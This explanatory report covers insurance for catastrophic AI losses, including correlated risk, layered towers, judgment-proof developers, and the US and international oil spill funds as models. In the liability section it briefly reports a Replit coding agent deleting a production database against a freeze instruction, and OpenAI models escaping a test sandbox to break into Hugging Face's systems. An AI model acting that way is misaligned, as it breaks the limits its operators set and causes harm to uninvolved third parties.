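# Pooled industry funds and government-backed reinsurance for catastrophic AI losses

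## Why could an AI catastrophe cost more than any firm or insurer can pay?

Pooled industry funds and government-backed reinsurance are two ways to pay for disasters that cost more than the responsible firm or its insurers can afford. In a pooled fund, firms in an industry contribute money before or after a loss. With government-backed reinsurance, the state promises to pay part of the largest claims, so private insurers keep selling cover. Governments and industries have set up these schemes for oil spills, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, where major losses are rare but a single event can cost billions of dollars.

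Some insurers, lawyers and AI researchers now want a similar scheme for artificial intelligence. Their concern is tail risk, meaning a loss that is very unlikely in any year but extremely large if it happens. An AI system might help someone attack a power grid or spread a disease, or a fault in one widely used model might hit thousands of businesses on the same day. Liability on that scale could exceed everything that a frontier developer owns. (Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.)

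### How pooling works, and why shared causes defeat it

An insurer makes large, unpredictable losses affordable by pooling many of them. Suppose 10,000 businesses each face a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, meaning that one business's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the yearly total usually stays close to that figure, with a standard deviation of about $10 million. With $130 million, the insurer could pay every claim in nearly every year, and each business could pay a fixed premium of about $13,000 instead of facing a small chance of losing $1 million.

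Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses run the same software, and the 1% is the chance of this software failing everywhere at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $10 billion. Losses that strike many policyholders at once because of a shared cause are called correlated losses. Selling more policies only increases the amount the insurer owes in the bad year.

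Even weak correlation between policies makes an insurer's total losses much more variable. If the losses on each of n policies have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For the 10,000 policies above, the standard deviation of the total is $10 million when ρ is zero, but about $100 million when ρ is just 0.01. The standard deviation per policy never falls below σ√ρ, however many customers the insurer has.

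Much of the AI economy depends on a few suppliers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put more than 80% of business deployments on models from just three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A flaw in one of those models could spread to every product that runs on it. The report also lists shared causes outside the models themselves, including an outage at a large cloud company, a security hole in a common protocol, and a court ruling that widens liability for everyone at the same moment. Some things pull the other way. Most application developers keep a backup with a second provider, and each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. (The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market. The co-authors, who come from insurers,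 universities and AI companies, do not all endorse every claim.)

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could survive one very large claim from one AI company, but not a single mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and cites a precedent in ordinary software, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty update from a security company crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

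### Dividing one loss into layers

Insurers seldom carry a very large risk alone. They and their customers divide it into layers, each covered by one payer, and the insurance trade calls the full set of layers a tower. The first layer is the retention, which the responsible firm or its insurer must bear. Insurers take the next layer and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover part of their losses. An industry pool can sit above the reinsurers. Above the pool there may be a government backstop, which is a state commitment to pay, lend or reinsure once the private layers are used up.

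The figures in this table are invented, and show how such a tower would divide a loss of $50 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| First $0.5 billion | The firm (its retention) | $0.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion to $2 billion | Insurers | $1.5 billion |
| $2 billion to $10 billion | Reinsurers, by reimbursing the insurers | $8 billion |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Industry pool | $20 billion |
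| Above $30 billion | The state | $20 billion |

Each payer owes nothing until the layers below it run out. A $1 billion loss would cost the firm and its insurers $0.5 billion each, and nobody higher up would pay anything. The upper layers therefore pay very rarely, but the sums are enormous when they do. A state can bear that risk more easily than a company because it can borrow against decades of future taxes. Trout and colleagues sketch a similar tower for frontier AI, with private insurers at the bottom and the government at the top.

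Most of the argument over any such scheme is about how much of a loss each party should pay. A low retention (the amount a firm must pay before other cover begins) leaves the firm with little at stake, while a high one may exceed what the firm can pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a firm with $60 billion of assets causes $200 billion of harm. A court can order it to pay the whole sum, but shareholders are not liable for their company's debts, so the victims can collect at most $60 billion. Victims or taxpayers bear the remaining loss of at least $140 billion.

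That shortfall also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then $200 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $60 million. A safety programme that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save society more than it cost, but the shareholders would lose money on it. Liability law can therefore supply only 30% of the incentive that the expected harm would justify. Managers also care about their reputations and about not hurting people, so this figure does not predict how careful the firm would be.

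In principle, insurance could supply the rest. If an insurer covered the full $200 billion and charged according to the risk, the firm would pay the whole expected cost through its premiums. But no insurer sells a policy of that size. Insurance can also create moral hazard, meaning that a firm may take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. A fund that paid the missing $140 billion would help the victims a great deal, but it would not by itself make the firm more careful and might make it less so.

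Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly promise in advance to withhold relief after a disaster or to let a critical sector collapse. If they are right, then whether or not the state sets up a scheme, taxpayers already carry much of the top layer of risk and collect no premium for it.

### Who needs cover, and for what

Model developers need insurance against lawsuits over what their models do, and so do businesses that use those models in their own work, such as banks and hospitals. Injured third parties rarely buy AI insurance, so they depend on someone else having insurance or assets when they sue.

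Insurers also separate liability to others from first-party loss, which is damage to the policyholder's own systems, business or reputation. Air Canada faced liability when its customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and it had to pay the customer C$812. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a business's production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, the business suffered a first-party loss. One event can easily cause both kinds. If a model provider fails for a week, a business that depends on it loses sales, and its customers may sue it for their own losses. A pool that covered only the liability of AI developers would not directly cover the lost sales.

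Contracts push much of the risk away from developers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several providers agree to cover customers against infringement claims. Such promises can be expensive, and Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

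A contract cannot limit claims by people who never agreed to it, though. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models when they escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to fund defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account. The incident did little lasting damage. In a catastrophe, most of the injured would also have no contract with the developer, so no contract would limit their claims, but they could collect only what the developer and its insurers could pay.

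### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Most AI cover is "silent", meaning that the policy does not mention AI, so its general terms cover AI losses by default. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was silent as of March 2026. Insurers never priced that exposure, and many are now trying to remove it.

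US insurers generally need approval from state regulators to change standard policy wording. By April 2026 regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. One very broad clause, proposed by W.R. Berkley, bars any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void the defendant's cover merely by mentioning AI. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many insurers have stopped covering AI, because insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. A good deal of silent cover, under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, was still in force.

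There is a small specialist market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla AI offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. That may be enough for a company whose chatbot gives bad financial advice, but it is far below what a frontier developer might owe.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with Aon as broker. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that limit, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case over training data that involved no physical harm. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, but how much Anthropic paid from its own money is unclear. CSIS describes the settlement as a charge on the company's balance sheet, whereas Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says only that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds.

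According to Tufts Now, insurers are holding back because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be exceedingly high. The cases so far are of little help in estimating losses, since they range from C$812 at Air Canada to $1.5 billion at Anthropic. Data also becomes outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can finish unaided has been doubling about every four months, so a claims record from two years ago describes a much weaker technology.

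Some firms insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting one up. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth* (Naik, 2026) counts more than 6,000 captives worldwide and reports that data-centre owners increasingly use them for risks such as construction and storm damage. But unless a captive buys reinsurance, it pays claims with the parent company's money. It can therefore help the company absorb a bad year, but not liabilities that exceed the company's assets.

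Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has warned that private insurance may not cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. Its prospectus, the document a company files with US securities regulators before it first sells shares to the public, came out on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm from such an incident. Capacity here means the capital insurers are willing to commit to one kind of risk. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) quotes a further warning that the company's present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies draft such warnings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits by shareholders,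 and they tend to list everything that could go wrong. The passage gives no probability or dollar figure.

### How large the losses could be

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cause losses below about $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and they say events in the low tens of billions would already strain private insurers. OpenAI's reported $300 million would cover 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

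Past disasters give some sense of scale, as long as direct damage (deaths, injuries and wrecked property) is counted separately from lost output (the goods and services an economy fails to produce afterwards). All the figures in the table come from Trout and colleagues and are for the United States. Those for the September 11 attacks and COVID-19 are in 2026 dollars.

| Event | Direct damage | Total, or lost output | Status |
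|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Not separated | Some tens of billions in total | Estimate of a real event |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | About $56 billion ($14 billion for lives, $42 billion for property) | About $150 billion in total | Estimate of a real event |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Over $10 trillion (health-related) | About $20 trillion in total | Estimate of a real event |
| Severe AI disaster | About $100 billion | Several trillion in lost output over five years | Scenario |

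In the last row's scenario, lost output is twenty or thirty times the direct damage or more, but the size of that multiplier is close to a guess. After September 11 the total was under three times the direct damage, and for COVID-19 it was about twice. Trout and colleagues base their estimate of trillions on an analogy with models of very large cyberattacks, and they say that research has yet to explore AI catastrophes in detail. They suggest that the damage might spread as insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors pull out. This mechanism is believable, and something like it happened on a smaller scale in 2001, when insurers excluded terrorism from their policies and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans.

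The direct damage is the more useful number for designing a fund, because much of the lost output would never become a legal claim against an AI developer. US courts generally do not let a business recover lost trade from a wrongdoer who did it no physical harm. The $100 billion of direct damage alone is more than 300 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover and more than all the assets of the firm in the example above.

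So far no AI system has caused a loss close to this size. The largest AI payout in these sources is Anthropic's copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues see the worst cases becoming more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025, though they expect each of those suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Predictions of losses of $50 billion or more are based on what the models may soon be able to do, since there is no claims history to use. No payment could compensate for some of the harms that people fear most, above all human extinction.

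### Are fears about insurability exaggerated?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Some existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning AI ("silent cover"), and cover that names AI expressly has begun to appear in small amounts. Cyber insurance started in the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also argue that courts and insurers should address AI liability by category rather than as a single problem, so that trouble insuring one kind, such as liability for bodily injury and property damage, need not affect the others.

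This argument is persuasive for everyday losses, and even people who worry about catastrophes accept much of it. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI agents could get layered insurance cover reaching into the billions by 2030, if insurers cooperate on data and standards. Silent cover, where existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, is less secure than it looks because insurers have been getting permission to exclude those losses. But cyber insurers also introduced exclusions first and specialist products later.

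The comparison with cyber insurance is weaker because businesses are adopting AI much faster than the roughly twenty years that, according to CSIS, cyber insurance took to mature. CSIS also cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

The bigger weakness is tail risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI, and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The record of cyber insurance suggests that this pessimism about insurance is justified. Cyber insurers grew partly by refusing the largest shared losses. They excluded attacks by foreign states and failures of critical infrastructure, and set low limits on other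 catastrophes. Bonds have added very little capacity there, about 0.5% of the market by Trout and colleagues' figures. If US cyber insurers collect $16.6 billion a year, that entire sum would cover about a third of one $50 billion event. AI insurance could become a thriving business, as Abraham and Sharkey expect, and still leave victims and the state to bear most of a loss that size.

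## How does the US oil spill fund raise money and limit what it pays?

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act makes the owner or operator of a leaking ship or facility liable for the cleanup and the damage. A federal fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, can cover costs that the liable party doesn't pay. For most of the fund's life, its main income came from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. The fund now holds more than $10 billion, but it can pay no more than $1.5 billion for any one spill.

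The Coast Guard runs the fund through its National Pollution Funds Center. The United States does not belong to the treaty-based funds that most other countries use for tanker spills, so the US fund operates under separate rules.

### How a claim reaches the fund

Suppose a tanker spills oil near a harbour, and a fishing business loses $40,000 of catch. The business first sends its claim to the "responsible party", here the tanker's owner or operator, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The responsible party can escape liability only by showing that the cause was an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of certain third parties.

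If the responsible party refuses to pay, or fails to settle within 90 days, the business can go to court or take its claim to the fund. Coast Guard staff check that the oil caused the loss and that the amount is right, then pay. The government then takes over the business's claim and can sue the responsible party for the $40,000, plus interest and legal costs. Whatever it recovers goes back into the fund. If nobody can identify the polluter, or the polluter has no money, the fund bears the loss.

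Because cleanup can't wait 90 days, the Coast Guard can spend $50 million a year from the fund on emergencies without a new vote in Congress, and it can get an advance of up to $100 million more. Officials used such an advance in fiscal 2026 to continue the cleanup after an explosion at Smitty's Supply, a Louisiana lubricants company, according to OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, a published record of federal spending approvals.

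A polluter that pays more than its legal limit on liability can also ask the fund to reimburse the excess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Up to that limit, the fund only advances money that the polluter still owes, but beyond it the fund works more like a layer of insurance, with the companies that paid the levy covering a loss that someone else caused.

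### The liability cap and the payout cap

A liability cap is a legal limit on what the responsible party owes. The Act sets different caps for different kinds of ship and facility. The caps for ships rise with gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

| Source of the spill | Cap in the 1990 Act | Cap after the 2023 adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $1,200 per ton or $10 million, whichever is greater | $2,500 per ton or about $21.5 million, whichever is greater |
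| Single-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | Same as above | $4,000 per ton or about $29.6 million, whichever is greater |
| Cargo ships and other non-tank vessels | $600 per ton or $0.5 million, whichever is greater | $1,300 per ton or about $1.1 million, whichever is greater |
| Onshore facility | $350 million | About $726 million |
| Offshore facility, such as a well | All cleanup costs, plus $75 million of damages | All cleanup costs, plus about $168 million of damages |

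The Act requires federal agencies to raise the caps in line with consumer prices at least every three years. They were slow to start, and the offshore cap on damages stayed at $75 million until the end of 2014, when regulators raised it by almost 80%. Congress raised the caps for ships in 2006 and set a higher cap for single-hulled tankers, which spill more easily when they run aground.

Congress capped what the fund can spend on one event at $1 billion, of which no more than $500 million could go to natural resource damage, meaning harm to wildlife and to public land and water. A defence act for fiscal 2023 raised those limits to $1.5 billion and $750 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap is meant to stop a single spill from emptying the fund.

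For example, a double-hulled tanker of 30,000 gross tons has a liability cap of $75 million. If it causes $200 million of harm and the cap holds, the owner pays $75 million and the fund can pay the other $125 million. If it causes $3 billion of harm, the owner still pays $75 million, the fund stops at $1.5 billion, and $1.425 billion is left unpaid. The Act provides no government backstop above the fund. Congress could vote more money afterward, but victims would have no right to it.

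### How a polluter loses its cap

The owner in that example keeps its cap only if it has behaved properly before and after the spill. A responsible party owes the full amount if any of these things happened:

- Its gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct caused the spill.
- Its breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill.
- It knew of the spill and failed to report it as the law requires.
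- It refused reasonable help to the officials in charge of the cleanup.
- It disobeyed an official cleanup order without good reason.

For the first two causes on the list, misconduct by an employee or contractor counts as the company's own. The safety-rule test is the stricter of the two, because a company can lose its cap over a breach that no court would call gross negligence, if that breach caused the spill. Serious accidents often involve some breach of the rules, so a company planning for a disaster can't safely assume that its liability will stop at the cap.

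Unlimited liability doesn't help victims if the company has no assets, and many ships belong to companies that own nothing else. The Act therefore requires proof of financial responsibility. The owner or operator of a ship of more than 300 gross tons generally needs a Coast Guard certificate, which requires proof that they can pay up to the ship's liability cap through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or their own assets. Victims can claim directly against the insurer or guarantor. Operators of offshore wells in federal waters must show that they can pay at least $35 million, rising to $150 million for those with the largest possible spills. The Act doesn't require such proof for onshore facilities.

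This proof guarantees payment only up to a fixed sum. When misconduct removes the cap on the 30,000-ton tanker, its owner owes $200 million instead of $75 million, but the certificate doesn't require any insurer to pay the extra $125 million. Losing the cap is therefore a much stronger threat to a large oil company than to a firm that is judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages). An offshore operator's proof covers less than it owes even when the cap applies, because the operator must pay all the cleanup costs, which can reach billions of dollars.

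### The levy and its lapses

Refinery operators pay the levy on crude oil arriving at US refineries, and importers pay it on petroleum products they bring into the country, according to *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025) by NEFI, a fuel dealers' trade group. Companies do not owe the levy simply because they own tankers.

Congress created the fund in 1986, and the levy took effect at 5 cents a barrel in January 1990. The rate rose to 8 cents under a 2008 law and to 9 cents in 2017. Congress has repeatedly let the levy expire. The longest gap ran from the end of 1994 to 2006, and by the end of fiscal 2006 the fund's balance was down to $485 million. The levy also lapsed briefly in early 2018, with Deloitte dating its reinstatement to March 1, and again for all of 2019.

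The most recent authority to collect the oil spill levy expired on December 31, 2025. IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that oil companies would owe only a separate 18-cent tax, which pays for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, unless Congress changed the law. The Tax Adviser described the levy as still lapsed in mid-2026. Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists no tax title in that bill, a large energy permitting measure introduced in September 2026 that might have been a chance to revive the levy. The levy therefore appears not to be in force in late 2026.

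The fund is still growing without the levy. These figures come from the White House (2026) budget for fiscal 2027. US fiscal years end on September 30, so the 2026 column includes the levy's last three months.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 (actual) | 2026 (estimate) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 332 | 129 | 0 |
| Interest | 349 | 380 | 407 |
| Fines and penalties | 68 | 87 | 86 |
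| Money recovered from polluters | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Spending voted from the fund | 176 | 216 | 201 |
| Balance at end of year | 10,251 | 10,639 | 10,939 |

The fund now earns more from interest alone than it spends. It earns this interest by lending its $10 billion balance to the US Treasury, so the balance is a claim on the federal government rather than cash held separately.

Critics see the levy's expiry as a gift to the industry. An opinion piece on Common Dreams argues that it exposes the country to the risk of another Exxon Valdez or Deepwater Horizon. The Congressional Research Service describes the same worry, that a very large spill could threaten the fund, but also the argument that a balance this size makes the levy unnecessary. The lapse does little harm for now, because the fund could pay the $1.5 billion maximum six times over. A larger balance would help the victims of one enormous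 spill only if Congress also raised the payout cap.

Congress has also treated the levy as a source of general revenue. In late May 2010, while oil was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, the House passed a bill to raise it from 8 to 34 cents a barrel, which would have brought in $11.8 billion over about a decade. The Senate Budget Committee's *Increase in Oil Spill Tax Not Used for Oil Spills* (2010) objected that senators planned to use the increase to offset extra spending on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The increase never became law. An industry that pays into a government-held fund has some reason to fear that its rate could come to depend on the state of the budget instead of the risk.

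### What happened after Deepwater Horizon

The Gulf spill is the largest accident the Act has covered. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the BP well beneath it leaked more than 100 million gallons of oil over nearly three months. The cap on BP's damages was still $75 million, the figure set in 1990, because regulators had not yet adjusted it for inflation. But BP and the other responsible parties eventually paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service.

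The cap made almost no difference. It never applied to cleanup, on which BP spent about $14 billion. Within months, BP also waived the cap on damages, while denying gross negligence, and agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. It probably gave up little, since a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent, and it would very likely have lost the cap in court anyway, though years later. BP could also afford to pay, and it had a large American business to protect.

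BP faced separate penalties under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution. The maximum fine at that time was $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the polluter had been grossly negligent. The judge put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, so his finding of gross negligence raised the maximum from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion.

The fund played a small part in paying for the Deepwater Horizon spill, the worst in US history. By the end of May 2011 it had spent more than $600 million, mostly to pay federal agencies for their work, and the government billed BP and its partners for the costs. BP had by then repaid about $700 million to federal agencies. Its direct payments to victims and cleanup crews didn't count towards the fund's payout cap, which was still $1 billion, so the fund never reached its limit. The fund also receives $76 million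 a year until 2031 from the Clean Water Act settlement. With this money and the repayments, it has probably gained more from the spill than it spent.

The result could have been very different if the operator had been smaller, with $500 million of assets and $150 million of insurance, the most that the proof rules demand. It could have paid at most $650 million, whether or not a court removed its liability cap. With $1 billion from the fund, the total would have been $1.65 billion, or $2.15 billion under today's payout cap. Even the larger sum is less than a sixth of what BP spent on cleanup alone, which excludes compensation for fishing businesses and hotels. Wealthy partners would have narrowed the gap, because the Act makes companies that share an offshore lease jointly liable. (Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the BP well, paid BP $4 billion to settle its share.) Without such partners,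 Gulf residents and taxpayers would have borne most of the loss.

Deepwater Horizon shows that strict liability works against a company as rich as BP, but it didn't test whether the fund could cope with a catastrophe. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* suggested that Congress might consider an industry-financed fund like the nuclear industry's, to supplement or replace the existing system. It also gave the argument against change, which is that catastrophic spills in US waters have been rare and the costs of a system able to withstand one might not be worth paying. Congress raised the payout cap twelve years later but otherwise kept the structure.

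### Does anything in the scheme reward care?

The levy does not reward companies for preventing spills. At 9 cents a barrel, a refinery that took in 200,000 barrels a day owed about $6.6 million a year, whether its suppliers used the safest tankers or the most dangerous. A company could reduce its levy only by handling less oil. The people best placed to prevent a spill, such as a ship's captain or a drilling crew, often worked for employers that paid no levy.

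The levy is based on volume, but it does not cover all crude. The tax authorities concluded in 2011 that crude from oil sands falls outside the tax definition of "crude oil", although the fund must still respond to spills of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that this would cost the fund little unless the government failed to recover its money from the polluter, but some companies are protected by the fund without contributing to it.

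The incentive to take care comes from the owner's liability, which applies before the fund pays. Suppose the 30,000-ton tanker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $200 million spill, and better navigation equipment would halve that chance. The equipment would save society $100,000 a year on average. An owner sure of its $75 million cap would save only $37,500, so if it considered only its own costs, it would refuse to spend $50,000 a year on the equipment. If skipping the equipment broke a federal safety rule, the owner would be liable for the full $200 million and, provided it had the assets to pay, would find the equipment worth buying. The Act's misconduct rules thus restore much of the incentive that the cap removes.

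Penalties give shipowners a further reason to prevent spills, since they come on top of compensation and rise sharply with fault. Insurers can also encourage safety. A ship needs insurance to get its certificate, and an insurer that expects to pay the first $75 million has a reason to inspect the ship or charge a poor operator more. But the insurer has no direct stake in losses above that sum, and a shipowner with no other assets has little to lose from them.

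Congress set safety rules alongside these financial incentives. The Act phased out single-hulled tankers, with the last deadlines in 2015, and required ships and many facilities to prepare plans for responding to a worst-case spill. These rules apply to companies that couldn't pay for a disaster as well as to those that could, such as BP. They also make it hard for studies of whether the Act reduced spills to tell how much the financial incentives contributed.

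## How do the international oil funds divide costs between shipowners and oil importers?

In most coastal countries outside the United States, a treaty system splits the cost of tanker spills between shipowners and oil importers. The tanker's owner pays first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for damage above that limit through the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, or IOPC Funds. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the funds have dealt with more than 150 spills since 1978 and paid £823 million in compensation.

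Shipowners and oil companies first divided these costs through voluntary schemes. When the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and polluted the British and French coasts, victims had little hope of recovering their losses under existing law. In 1969 tanker owners set up TOVALOP, under which they agreed to pay cleanup costs up to a limit. Oil companies added CRISTAL in 1971 to pay for damage above that limit. Over the same years, governments negotiated the Civil Liability Convention for shipowners and the Fund Convention for oil companies, but the two treaties took most of a decade to come fully into force. The voluntary schemes provided compensation in the meantime and lasted until 1997. Governments revised both treaties in 1992, and the revised versions now apply.

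### The three layers

The treaties set their limits in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of major currencies. The dollar figures below come from the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), which uses the March 31, 2025 rate of $1.3287 per SDR.

| Layer | Who pays | Limit in SDRs | Limit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's liability | The owner or its insurer | 4.51 million for a tanker of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 for each further ton, up to 89.77 million | $5.99 million, plus $838 for each further ton, up to $119.3 million |
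| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in all member states | 203 million, including the owner's payment | $269.7 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in the 34 states that have joined it | 750 million, including both layers below | $997 million |

The owner's liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. An owner can avoid liability only by proving that the spill was caused by war, a grave natural disaster, sabotage by a third party or a public authority's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil (crude, heavy fuel oil and other kinds that don't quickly evaporate) must have insurance up to the owner's liability limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. In return, the treaty caps what the owner owes and bars claims against the crew, the pilot, the charterer and the ship's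 manager.

The 1992 Fund pays when the damage exceeds the shipowner's liability limit. It also pays when the owner has a valid defence, such as that a natural disaster caused the spill, or when neither the owner nor its insurer has enough money. It doesn't cover acts of war.

Under the treaties, the owner of the 30,000-ton tanker from the US examples would owe at most SDR 4.51 million plus 25,000 times SDR 631, or about $27 million, compared with $75 million in the United States. For a $200 million spill, the 1992 Fund would pay the other $173 million. For a $3 billion spill, victims in a Supplementary Fund country could collect up to $997 million, and those elsewhere up to $269.7 million.

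The treaty cap is also much harder to break than the US one. Victims must prove that the owner personally intended the damage, or acted recklessly while knowing that such damage would probably result, so gross negligence or a breach of safety rules isn't enough. This weakens the owner's financial reason to prevent a spill. The navigation equipment in the US example would save society $100,000 a year, but it would save the owner only about $13,500 under the treaty cap, compared with $37,500 under the US cap.

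### Levies after the spill

A company must contribute to the 1992 Fund if it received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a calendar year. Most of these companies are importers, but oil shipped from another port in the same country or from an offshore rig also counts. The IOPC Funds' *Internal Regulations* (2025) require governments to report each company's name and tonnage by April 30 of the following year. The companies then pay the fund directly, and a government is liable for a company's default only if it has volunteered to take on the debt.

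Unlike the US fund, the 1992 Fund collects most of its money after a spill. Its General Fund, with working capital of £19 million, pays administrative costs and the first SDR 4 million of each incident. If a spill costs more, the member states open a Major Claims Fund for that spill and collect contributions as the claims progress. These contributions are retrospective premiums, which members owe only after a loss.

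Each company's share depends on how much oil it received in the year before the spill. A company therefore can't reduce its share by importing less afterwards, and companies that enter the market later don't pay for earlier spills. Once the fund has settled all claims, it returns any surplus in the same proportions. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, companies paid £118 million in levies and got £51.2 million back.

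In November 2025 the member states decided to collect £34.5 million by March 2026. The largest part, £15 million, was for the Marine Honour, a tanker that leaked about 400 cubic metres of fuel oil after a dredger hit it at a Singapore terminal in June 2024. Because the spill happened in 2024, the levy was based on the oil that companies in the member states received in 2023, which totalled 1,440,562,215 tonnes. The rate was therefore £0.0104126 a tonne, so an importer that received 10 million tonnes in 2023 owed £104,126.

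The table shows what an importer would pay in total if it received 10 million tonnes of oil in each of the relevant years. The totals and rates come from the IOPC Funds' (2025) history of contributions.

| Purpose of levy | Total | Year of oil receipts | Levy per tonne | Importer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | £8 million | 2024 | £0.0055355 | £55,355 |
| Bow Jubail (Rotterdam, 2018) | £6.5 million | 2017 | £0.0042006 | £42,006 |
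| Princess Empress (Philippines, 2023) | £5 million | 2022 | £0.0034586 | £34,586 |
| Marine Honour (Singapore, 2024) | £15 million | 2023 | £0.0104126 | £104,126 |
| All four | £34.5 million | | | £236,073 |

The total is about a third of a penny per barrel, far below the 9 cents that the US levy charged until it lapsed. Like the US levy, it is not risk-rated, so it does not rise or fall with the payer's own measured risk.

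Companies nearly always pay their contributions. By November 2025 the 1992 Fund had received 99.58% of everything it had ever levied. Governments are less reliable about reporting how much oil those companies receive. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back to 1999. If a state falls two or more years behind on its reports, or one of its companies falls that far behind on its payments, the fund delays paying that government's own claims for a spill but still pays private victims there. Since late 2023 the fund's director has also been able to invoice companies based on estimated oil receipts.

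Some countries get cover without contributing. In 2024, 38 member states, including Russia (which exports its oil) and small islands with no refinery, received no oil that counted towards the levy. Importers elsewhere pay for spills on those countries' coasts. Indian companies contribute the most because India received 17% of the oil.

### What happens when the money runs out

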